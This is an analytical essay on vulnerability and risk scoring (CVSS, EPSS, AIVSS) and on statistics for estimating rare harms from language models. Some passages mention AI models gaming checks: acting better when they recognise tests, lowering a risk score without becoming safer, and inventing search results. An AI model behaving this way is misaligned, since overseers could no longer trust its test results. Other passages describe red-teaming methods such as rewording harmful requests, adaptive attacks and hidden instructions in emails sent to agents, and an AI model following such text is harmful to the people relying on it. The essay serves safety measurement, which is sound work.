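Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have criticised this arithmetic for years. Its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles reports of software flaws, complains in *Current state of practice* that nobody has justified the formula formally or empirically. The answers are ordinal grades, and their order alone doesn't justify multiplying the particular numbers assigned to them.

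Manion, who worked at the centre and had contributed to CVSS, also objected to how version 3 handles threats. Users can multiply the base score by 0.94 if somebody has only demonstrated an attack, or by 1.0 if a worm is spreading. For Heartbleed, the resulting scores are 7.1 and 7.5. The multiplier is also 1.0 if nobody has filled in the field, so a flaw that attackers are using everywhere gets the same multiplier as one that nobody has looked into.

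*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) explains how the scoring equation was chosen. FIRST's experts sorted some real flaws into five levels of severity, chose a range of scores for each level, and looked for an equation that put the flaws in the right ranges. No equation did this perfectly, so they allowed for an error of 0.5 points.

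To test the result, twelve of these experts compared 66 combinations of answers, which cover 90% of the flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers merged the twelve rankings and calculated how far the official scores would have to move to agree with the merged ranking. The average was 0.13 points and the maximum was 0.40. The formula therefore reproduces its maintainers' opinions closely, which is good evidence that it isn't arbitrary. The study didn't examine whether attackers share those opinions.

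### How far raters disagree

The formula's accuracy is of little use if raters answer the eight questions differently. For example, a flaw that gives an attacker full control and is otherwise as easy as possible to exploit scores 9.8 if the attack comes over a network and needs no help from a user. It scores 8.8 if a user has to open a file, and 7.8 if the rater also decides that opening a file makes the attack local.

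Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 CVSS users to rate common kinds of flaw. The users disagreed about these questions and about whether the damage reached beyond the flawed component. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% of these people changed the severity of at least one. If each person rated four flaws, as planned, a one-in-four chance of changing each rating would be enough to produce that figure, but ratings that change that often are still imprecise.

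Experience mattered less than problems with the questions themselves, so training may not help much. Of those surveyed, 85% thought CVSS was inconsistent and 80% still found it useful. Both can be true, because a rough score can be better than none for a company with thousands of flaws to sort.

Severity scores are too imprecise to support fine distinctions. CERT/CC's *Items With the Same Priority* puts the typical error in practice at 1.5 to 2.5 points. A flaw that scores 5.5 could therefore belong anywhere in the medium band, and ranking a 4.6 above a 4.5 is pointless.

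Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, propose dropping numerical scores. Their method leads an organisation through a short series of questions to one of four decisions, from "defer" to "immediate". They argue that numbers are more useful when people have data and agree on how to measure, and that neither was yet true of software flaws. They describe their method as a hypothesis that needs testing. Its advantage is that it produces a decision an organisation can act on, but "immediate" doesn't state a probability, so nobody can check its calibration.

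### Severe flaws and exploited flaws

More than half of all published vulnerabilities score 7.0 or higher. Only about 6% have ever shown signs of exploitation, according to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*. Even if every exploited vulnerability scored at least 7.0, a company that fixed everything in that range would find that at most about 12% of its fixes were for exploited vulnerabilities. Picking vulnerabilities at random would give about 6%, so the cut-off can at most double the hit rate.

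CERT/CC cites a 2012 study by Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci for the complaint that a high CVSS score doesn't predict which flaws attackers will commonly exploit. Bitsight's *CVSS Is a Little Bit of Risk* replies that it is a mistake to treat a number as either a measure of risk or not one at all. That seems right, because whether a flaw can be attacked over a network surely affects how attractive it is to criminals. But FIRST's experts chose how much weight to give this factor by judging severity, when they could have estimated it from data on attacks.

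### A forecast of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also publishes, derives its weights from data on attacks. Every day it estimates, for each published flaw, the probability that exploitation will be observed in the next 30 days.

The outcome data come from a few security companies that monitor their customers' networks. Jacobs, one of the system's creators, reports in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (2025) that around 12,000 vulnerabilities show evidence of exploitation each month. The model learns which features of a vulnerability tended to precede such activity, such as whether it would let an attacker run code and whether anyone has published code that exploits it.

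Version 1 used only 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet. It used a logistic formula to turn a score into a probability. Version 2 used more than 1,000 variables and replaced the formula with many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

A user can fix every flaw above a chosen probability. Cyentia found that with version 3 and a 10% cut-off, this covered 80% of the exploited flaws, and half of the flaws selected were exploited. If attackers exploit 10,000 flaws in a month, the user would have a list of 16,000 flaws, including 8,000 of the exploited ones.

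### Ranking and calibration in EPSS

The current version of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on data from 4 May, compared with 0.514 for version 4. Guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. These figures aren't comparable with those for QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which use a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The baseline of 0.025 suggests that guessing here scores the same as the share of flaws that attackers exploit. High scores on such a measure are much harder to achieve when exploitation is rare.

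The result is strong evidence that EPSS can rank flaws, though it comes from Empirical Security, the firm that builds the model. It isn't evidence that the probabilities are calibrated, because halving all of them would leave the order of the flaws and the score of 0.633 unchanged. The firm says it also improved calibration, but its announcement gives no figure for this.

Anyone with data on which flaws were exploited could easily check the scores. As a first check, the scores of all 318,000 flaws should add up to roughly the number that sensors detect being exploited in the next 30 days. The scores are public, but Mell and Spring note that the exploitation data needed for a thorough test isn't.

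Calibration matters most to people who put the probabilities into a risk model. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw whose score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 of the scoring model was due. Someone who only wants to know what to fix first could ignore the change, since both figures are low. In a chain of probabilities like SaferAI's, the change would multiply the expected damage from that flaw by almost 18. One flaw is little evidence about the scoring model as a whole, and two models can both be calibrated and still disagree about a single case.

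### Estimating what attackers have already used

EPSS scores tend to be too low for flaws that attackers already exploit, because the model's inputs don't include whether a flaw has been exploited before. Its makers know about this error and chose to accept it. When they tried including past exploitation, it came to dominate the model, which treated a flaw as safe if sensors had reported no attack on it. They advise users who have direct evidence of exploitation to trust it over EPSS.

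Evidence of which software flaws have been exploited is patchy. The best-known list, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had 1,228 entries in December 2024, when the public catalogue of known flaws had about 260,000. Part of the gap is deliberate, because CISA lists only exploited flaws that have a remedy and matter to the US government or critical infrastructure.

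In May 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published Mell and Spring's proposal for estimating what the lists miss. Their measure, called LEV for "likely exploited vulnerabilities", combines a flaw's past EPSS scores:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

Each *p* is the score at the start of a 30-day period. The formula gives the probability of at least one success in repeated tries, each with its own probability. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never had an EPSS score above 16%, but its scores over 20 periods combined to give a 70% probability that somebody had observed exploitation.

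LEV gave several hundred flaws a probability of almost 100%, and many were missing from the lists the researchers tested. But even a cut-off of 10% captured no more than 60% of CISA's list. There are so many low-probability flaws that attackers exploit a good number of them. LEV therefore can't replace a list of known cases.

The estimated totals also vary a lot with the data:

| Flaws published since | Number of flaws | Expected number exploited | Share |
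|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 66,125 | 1,006 | 1.5% |
| February 2022 | 94,440 | 4,410 | 4.7% |
| April 2021 | 112,754 | 9,791 | 8.7% |
| The beginning | 273,979 | 39,925 | 14.6% |

Older flaws have had more time to attract attackers, but the figures for older flaws also rely on earlier, less accurate versions of EPSS. The last share is more than twice the 6% that Cyentia reports. Either observers have missed most exploited flaws or the formula overestimates the total. Mell and Spring say the formula's margin of error is unknown.

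The formula may overestimate how many flaws attackers have exploited. Mell and Spring treat its result as a minimum, because EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. But a model that ignores past attacks may also give scores that are too high to similar flaws that attackers have never used. Suppose half of a group of flaws each have a 10% chance of exploitation every month and the other half have none. A score of 5% for every flaw is perfectly calibrated for the group every month. After 24 months, the formula gives each flaw a 71% probability of having been exploited, but attackers will have exploited only about 46% of them. Mell and Spring list wrong assumptions about independence among the possible errors, and this one could be large.

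### Ratings for whole organisations

Insurers and business customers care more about how likely a particular company is to have a breach. Several firms sell security ratings of companies based on what they can see from outside, such as badly configured servers or spam coming from a company's network.

Such a rating can discriminate very well between organisations that go on to have a breach and those that don't, yet most of the organisations it flags may never have one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 organisations have a breach in a given year, and the rating flags 90% of those 100 and 10% of the rest. It would flag 90 organisations that have a breach and 990 that don't, so a flagged organisation's chance of a breach would be about 8%, not 90%. An insurer could make good use of a group with eight times the average risk, provided it knew that the figure was 8%.

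A statistically significant link between ratings and incidents would not be enough to show that ratings predict incidents well, because even a small effect can be significant in a large sample. If 1,000 of 100,000 well-rated companies had an incident and 1,200 of 100,000 badly rated ones did, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. An insurer might adjust its prices for the difference, but it would be too small to matter much to a company choosing a supplier.

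Insurance claims are a better-defined outcome, since insurers know which customers have claimed. But insurers may turn away applicants with very poor security, who then don't appear in the claims data.

A simple comparison of breach rates can make well-rated organisations look less secure than badly rated ones, even when they are more secure, if they are more exposed or face more attackers. Suppose 8% of large companies with good ratings have a breach in a year, compared with 12% of those with bad ratings, and the figures for small companies are 1% and 2%. Good ratings go with fewer breaches in both groups. But if 80% of the well-rated companies are large and only 20% of the badly rated ones are, the overall breach rates are 6.6% for good ratings and 4.0% for bad ones. Raw breach rates are poor evidence for or against a rating unless the comparison accounts for the size and type of company.

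### What made EPSS possible

EPSS could become a forecast because its makers chose a definite event and a 30-day period, without which nobody could check what a probability meant. They also published the scores before the outcomes were known, and had sensors that reported thousands of outcomes every month. Without that data, they would have had to rely on expert opinion, as FIRST did for CVSS.

The event includes failed attacks as well as successful ones, so a flaw that criminals keep trying against fully patched systems can have a high score. It also leaves out attacks that no sensor detects, such as a spy agency's use of a flaw against a few embassies, which may never appear in the data.

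The score also isn't specific to any one organisation. Cyentia found that attacks on fewer than 5% of exploited flaws reach more than 10% of organisations. If a flaw has a 90% chance of being exploited somewhere, and the attacks would reach 2% of organisations, a typical organisation has a 1.8% chance of facing one. It would still need to know whether the attack would succeed and how much damage it would do.

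### Scores for AI flaws

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, is developing a scoring system for flaws in AI agents. Version 0.8 of the *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, dated March 2026, starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds factors such as how independently the agent acts and how many tools it can use. The result, like a CVSS score, is a number from 0 to 10.

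The added factors make sense because a hidden instruction in an email is more dangerous when the agent reading it can make payments than when it can only write summaries, and CVSS wasn't designed to capture this difference. But OWASP describes the result as "risk scoring" and wants it to inform decisions about whether to keep using an agent, which goes further than FIRST's claims for the underlying CVSS base score. A score of 8 isn't tied to a specific event or period, so no record of attacks could show that it should have been 6. CERT/CC also expects disagreements between CVSS raters to carry over into systems that add questions to CVSS.

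An AI version of EPSS would need an event that observers could recognise, such as a hidden instruction causing a deployed agent to send data to a stranger, and companies would need to report such events. Ordinary software flaws are easier to track because each has a catalogue number and sensors can often recognise attempts to exploit it. A weakness in a language model may change whenever its developer retrains it, and attackers can word the same attack in many ways. Forecasters might do better to predict incidents for a type of deployment, such as agents that can read outside email and make payments. If companies reported incidents involving 30 of 1,000 such agents over six months, forecasters would have a first base rate of 3% and could then check whether agents with higher AIVSS scores had incidents more often.

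## What a clean test shows about rare harms

A forecaster who sees incidents at 30 of 1,000 deployments can estimate the incident rate. But for the harms that worry people most, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, testers often have no failures to count. A test without failures still puts an upper limit on how common the harm is likely to be.

### The rule of three

If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of producing the harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The largest *p* that would still give a clean sheet 5% of the time is about:

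p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a death rate of up to 3%.

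If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.3%. For a service that received 10 million similar requests a day, that limit would allow 30,000 harmful answers a day, though the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful answers. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

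The rule also works for time, and it shows why nobody can confirm very low rates by testing alone. Supporting the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop for more than 340 years. Testing is also unlikely to reveal some individual software faults. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use.

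Zhao also separates testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail. Testers looking for faults choose hard cases on purpose. Finding no failures on hard prompts is encouraging, but the 3/n limit applies only to prompts drawn the same way as those tested.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people can go wrong when they combine or compare these limits, because each one is deliberately pessimistic. Suppose a tester sees no failures on 300 prompts in each of ten categories of harm. The limit is 1% for each category, and it is also 1% for the sum of the ten rates, rather than 10%, because if the rates added up to 1%, the tester would have had only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in any category. As an example of a misleading comparison, a new filter with no failures in 100 tries has a limit of 3%, while an old one with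 100 failures in 10,000 tries has an estimated rate of 1%. Someone who compared those two figures would choose the old filter, although the new one has never failed.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the test result with prior knowledge, and argues that "It is better to be candid than conservative". When a test finds no failures, the estimate depends heavily on that prior knowledge. After 520 clean prompts, a tester who first treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate a failure rate of 0.19%. Another standard "neutral" starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.10%. A tester who had good reason to expect a rate of 1 in 10,000 would lower that to about 1 in 10,500.

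### How far a clean sheet should change a belief

Bandana Kaur, of the security vendor APIsec's research lab, worked out in July 2026 how much evidence a clean sheet provides. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is *p* or that it is some fraction *r* of *p*. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a clean sheet on *n* prompts it is:

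[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

People can multiply the likelihood ratio by the odds they gave the higher rate before the test to get the odds they should give it afterwards. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on all 520 has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 44% chance, only slightly below the 50% they started with.

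Much smaller tests are informative about more common harms. If the rate is either 1% or 0.5%, finding no harmful responses on 458 prompts cuts the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of what they were.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a testing budget as the most that one result can change the odds. With 100,000 trials and *r* at 0.5, a clean test cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. She doesn't claim to know which harms are that rare.

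Setting *r* at 0.5 makes the two rates hard to tell apart because they are close together, but widening the gap wouldn't change the conclusion much. Against a perfectly safe model, the ratio for 520 prompts at 0.1% would be 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the boundary for 100,000 trials would be 0.7 in 100,000 instead of 1.4.

The change in odds needed depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. A regulator might think that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. If that regulator starts from even odds, they should want the odds of the higher rate to fall to 1 to 100. With *r* at 0.5, this takes 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

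### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

The same arithmetic applies to a test that finds exactly one failure. For a test of 520 prompts, the table gives the factor by which each result multiplies the odds of the higher rate.

| Rates compared | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

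When the harm is rare, a test with no failures is likely under either hypothesis, so it changes the odds little, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. In a test of 520 prompts, a single failure is stronger evidence than no failures when the higher rate is below about 0.13%. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

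Kaur stresses that above this point a clean test is the stronger evidence, in reply to people who think benchmarks are worthless. Her claim is true, but in the first two rows of the table a single failure isn't evidence of danger. At a failure rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so finding only one also favours the lower rate.

The points above concern how often a harm happens. Herley's asymmetry still holds when the question is whether a model can produce some rare output at all, and one reproducible failure is then far stronger evidence than a test that finds no failures.

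### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these standards to eight published test suites. Seven of them have at least 299 prompts, enough that a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt. None has the 2,995 prompts needed for the same assurance at a 0.1% rate. A model with that rate would pass all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, 73% of the time.

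It takes more prompts to show that one model is safer than another. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, testers would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The chance is 19% with HarmBench's 400 prompts, 23% with AdvBench's 520, and 59% with the largest suite's 2,100.

Kaur's audit considers only the sizes of the suites. She ran no models and assumed the harm rates. She acknowledges that two of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 harmless prompts check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Still, her arithmetic shows that zero failures on any one of these suites can't rule out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

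### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations assume independent trials, but test builders often write many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so each extra version adds less information than a new prompt would. Statisticians estimate the loss with the effective sample size:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 520 prompts come in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 95 independent prompts. With a correlation of 0.1, they give about as much as 274.

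Using 95 instead of 520 in the rule of three raises the upper limit from 0.57% to 3.2%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group. For the same 520 prompts, that model gives a limit of about 2%, which is lower than 3.2% but still more than three times the limit for independent prompts.

Companies rarely publish what readers need to make this correction. In a preliminary review of nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found one harm rate reported with exact counts of failures and trials, and none reported with a measure of how strongly results were correlated.

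For its report on Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. It reported four cases in which the model's response was more harmful than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 is 1.2%, but users receive individual responses, and Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The rate per response was 0.24% if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, and 1.2% if each produced five.

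### Attacks that succeed on every model

Red-teamers who adapt their attack as they go can learn much more from one trial than from one prompt on a fixed list. How much they learn depends on two probabilities. If their attack succeeds on an unsafe model with probability q₁ and on an acceptably safe one with probability q₀, a failed attack has the likelihood ratio:

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

If an attack has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model (q₁) and a 10% chance against a safe one (q₀), one failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. Kaur calculates that if an unsafe model responds harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.05%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful response, to reduce the odds by the same factor.

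If the attack succeeds 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, the ratio is 1, and neither a success nor a failure is evidence about which kind of model the testers have. If it succeeds 90% of the time on unsafe models and 85% on safe ones, five failed attacks are slightly weaker evidence than the single failure above. The attack success rate on unsafe models can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out q₀, the success rate on safe models.

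Testers can estimate q₁ by attacking a model known to have the flaw. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts is safe enough. A failed attack is also less informative if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial means starting again, preferably with a different expert. As with bug hunts, the result covers only the methods the testers used. Defences that stopped most known attacks in tests have failed against people who adapted their requests.

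### Forecasting from near misses

In a clean test, every prompt counts equally as a pass, although some may have come close to causing a failure. A model might have a one-in-a-billion chance of answering one forbidden request and a one-in-500 chance of answering another. If testers tried each once, they would probably see two refusals.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast failures that haven't happened yet. This is the main reply to the argument that small tests are nearly useless for rare harms. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They measure each prompt's probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour and convert it into a score:

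ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises as *p* rises. They take the ten highest scores and compare each with *S*, the share of test prompts that score higher. If the tail of the scores has the right shape, the points lie near a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in 100,000 would exceed, even if the testers tried only 1,000.

In terms of *p*, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the exponent by the same number, which is 2 in this invented example.

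| Number of prompts | Highest *p* to expect among them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ (1 in 100 million) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² (1 in 100) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ (1 in 10) | Forecast |

Someone who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly find that none worked. But according to the forecast, a set of 100,000 prompts will probably include one that works about a tenth of the time.

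The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods. For a wide range of distributions, the highest values in large samples approximately follow one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which gives a straight line here. They justify this assumption partly by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the method's accuracy in tests is better support for it.

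The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

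Most of these forecasts were for the probability that a model would write one exact sentence, which researchers can calculate directly. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead sampled real answers and checked them for a telltale word. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and they correctly predicted whether the highest *p* would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that the mix of prompts will be the same in use as in the test, which excludes attackers who adapt, as Jones and colleagues point out. It also assumes that the test is large enough to reach the straight part of the tail, and that the line stays straight beyond that point. The largest deployments they simulated were up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under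 Best-of-N Sampling* also forecasts from a small test, but it forecasts the results of more tries at the same requests rather than the results of new requests.

### Measuring very small probabilities

To use this method for harmful answers in general, testers need to measure tiny probabilities with little compute. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples will contain none about 95% of the time.

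Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, get round this with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from this unsafe version, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimate = average of (probability under original model / probability under unsafe model) × h

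Here *h* is 1 if a judge calls the answer harmful and 0 if not. If 200 of 500 answers are harmful, and each was 4,000 times more likely under the unsafe version, the estimate is 0.4 / 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. On five small models, this method's estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The results also show that testing one wording of a request reveals little about how a model will respond to other wordings. The researchers had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 19% with a reworded version. A tester who used only the original wording would have thought the model almost perfectly safe on that subject.

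Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst case among the other 70%. But the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. They appear to have split the reworded requests at random, in which case nearly every original request had versions in both groups. Their test was therefore much easier than forecasting the worst case among new requests at a far larger scale. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

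Other researchers look for the prompts on which a model is likely to fail. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that failures on simple maths problems are concentrated in a few inputs. For one model, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling balls occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By testing such inputs more often and correcting for this when they estimated the failure rate, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs. This worked because the problems were templates with blanks to fill in, and few harmful requests come in that form.

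*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events using only a model's answers. The method breaks a rare event into steps. At each step, it keeps the most extreme tenth of the results and searches near them for more extreme ones, so three steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. With 3,700 queries, the researchers estimated a probability of about 1 in 4,300 that Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a medium reasoning setting, would produce at least 6,000 tokens (pieces of text).

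Long, repetitive output costs money, but it is not the kind of harm that seriously worries regulators. The prompts were also artificial strings of words, and generating them from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates greatly. One Nvidia model ran past 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of one set of prompts and 0.93% of another. Eshra and colleagues rightly say that their figures do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

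### Kinds of prompt that the test missed

Measuring each prompt more accurately can't reveal the risk from a dangerous kind of prompt that never appears in the test. If one prompt in 10,000 is this kind, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while 100,000 prompts in deployment would contain about ten. If the test contains none, the forecaster is extending a trend fitted only to the safer prompts.

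Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour they forecast was a response that begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of 2,050. An error this large over such a short extrapolation weakens the case for relying on forecasts that extend from thousands of prompts to billions.

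A model's behaviour on common prompts may reveal nothing about its behaviour on rare ones, so a better forecasting formula wouldn't necessarily help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast results on the deployment set from results on the test set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In their main version, they block the parts of each update that would raise a prompt's risk score, so that the model doesn't become predictable by becoming more dangerous.

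In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. A version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. A model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply than the score can detect. The researchers looked for this in longer replies from one of their larger models and found no leaks. But the training prompts have to include the rare, dangerous kinds, so the method can't make a model predictable on a kind of prompt nobody has thought to collect.

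## Whether rates measured in tests match rates in use

Even a test that records many failures can give the wrong rate for ordinary use, because its prompts are rarely the ones people send. Most tests also don't measure how severe each failure is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for instance by citing earlier research or industry standards. The other 174 would count a crude joke and instructions for making a bomb as one failure each.

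### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Yu and colleagues weight Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate in each of four categories by that category's share of real queries. The failure rates come from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and the shares come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The fourth column below shows the product of the failure rate and the share, and the last column shows the result printed in the paper.

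| Category | Failure rate | Share of queries | Failures per 100,000 queries | As printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 6.9 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 | 120 |

The printed figures for violence and sexual content seem to be swapped. They make violence almost ten times as common as sexual content, when it should be about a sixth as common. The mistake doesn't affect the argument for weighting. Violence looks like the model's worst category on the test alone, but sexual content would be far more common in use.

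Risk depends on severity as well as frequency. By these figures, the model complies with about 820 requests for sexual content for every one about self-harm. Someone who thinks a bad reply about self-harm does 1,000 times as much damage should still address self-harm first, but few benchmarks include a severity scale that could settle which harm to prioritize.

Weighting can also change a comparison between models. In their own benchmark of replies to troubled teenagers, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury. But they estimate that ChatGPT has about 46,200 such interactions with American teenagers each month, and Claude about 2,300. After weighting for severity and for how far the replies fell short, the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high.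 The whole gap comes from ChatGPT's larger number of users, since Claude's figure per interaction is about 1.5 times as high as ChatGPT's. A regulator could use the factor of 14 to decide which company to examine first, but a parent choosing a chatbot would need the per-interaction figure instead.

Weighting adjusts how much each category counts, but it relies on the test prompts within a category being like the real ones. Suppose a model fails on 2% of blunt requests for something forbidden and on 40% of requests that build up to it over a long conversation. If half of real requests are of the second kind, the failure rate in use is 21%, but a benchmark of blunt requests would show 2%. Even with the correct share of queries for the category, the weighted estimate would be about a tenth of the true rate.

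### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI try to avoid this problem by replacing test prompts with recent conversations between users and a model already in use. They pick user messages at random, keep each conversation up to that message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. A language model acting as grader then labels each reply, and the share it flags in each category is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

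The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracks 20 categories, of which eleven concern what a reply contains, such as hate or sexual material, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing web search results.

Williams and colleagues compare their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first uses adversarial prompts, which OpenAI collects from real conversations because they led earlier models to misbehave. The second assumes that each rate will be the same as it was for the previous model.

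Adversarial prompts did not reliably predict even whether a rate would rise or fall. Among the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the adversarial prompts in 7 (54%). When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, the failure rate on adversarial prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

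Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism, where no model failed on any prompt. The test therefore predicted no change each time, which the researchers count as wrong. This is fair, because a test that every model passes can't show that the rate in use is about to rise fivefold, as it did for extremism with GPT-5.4. But when the adversarial prompts did predict a rise or fall, they were right in 7 of 10 cases.

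The 92% also depends on leaving out small changes, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be small. Across all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the adversarial prompts were right in 16.

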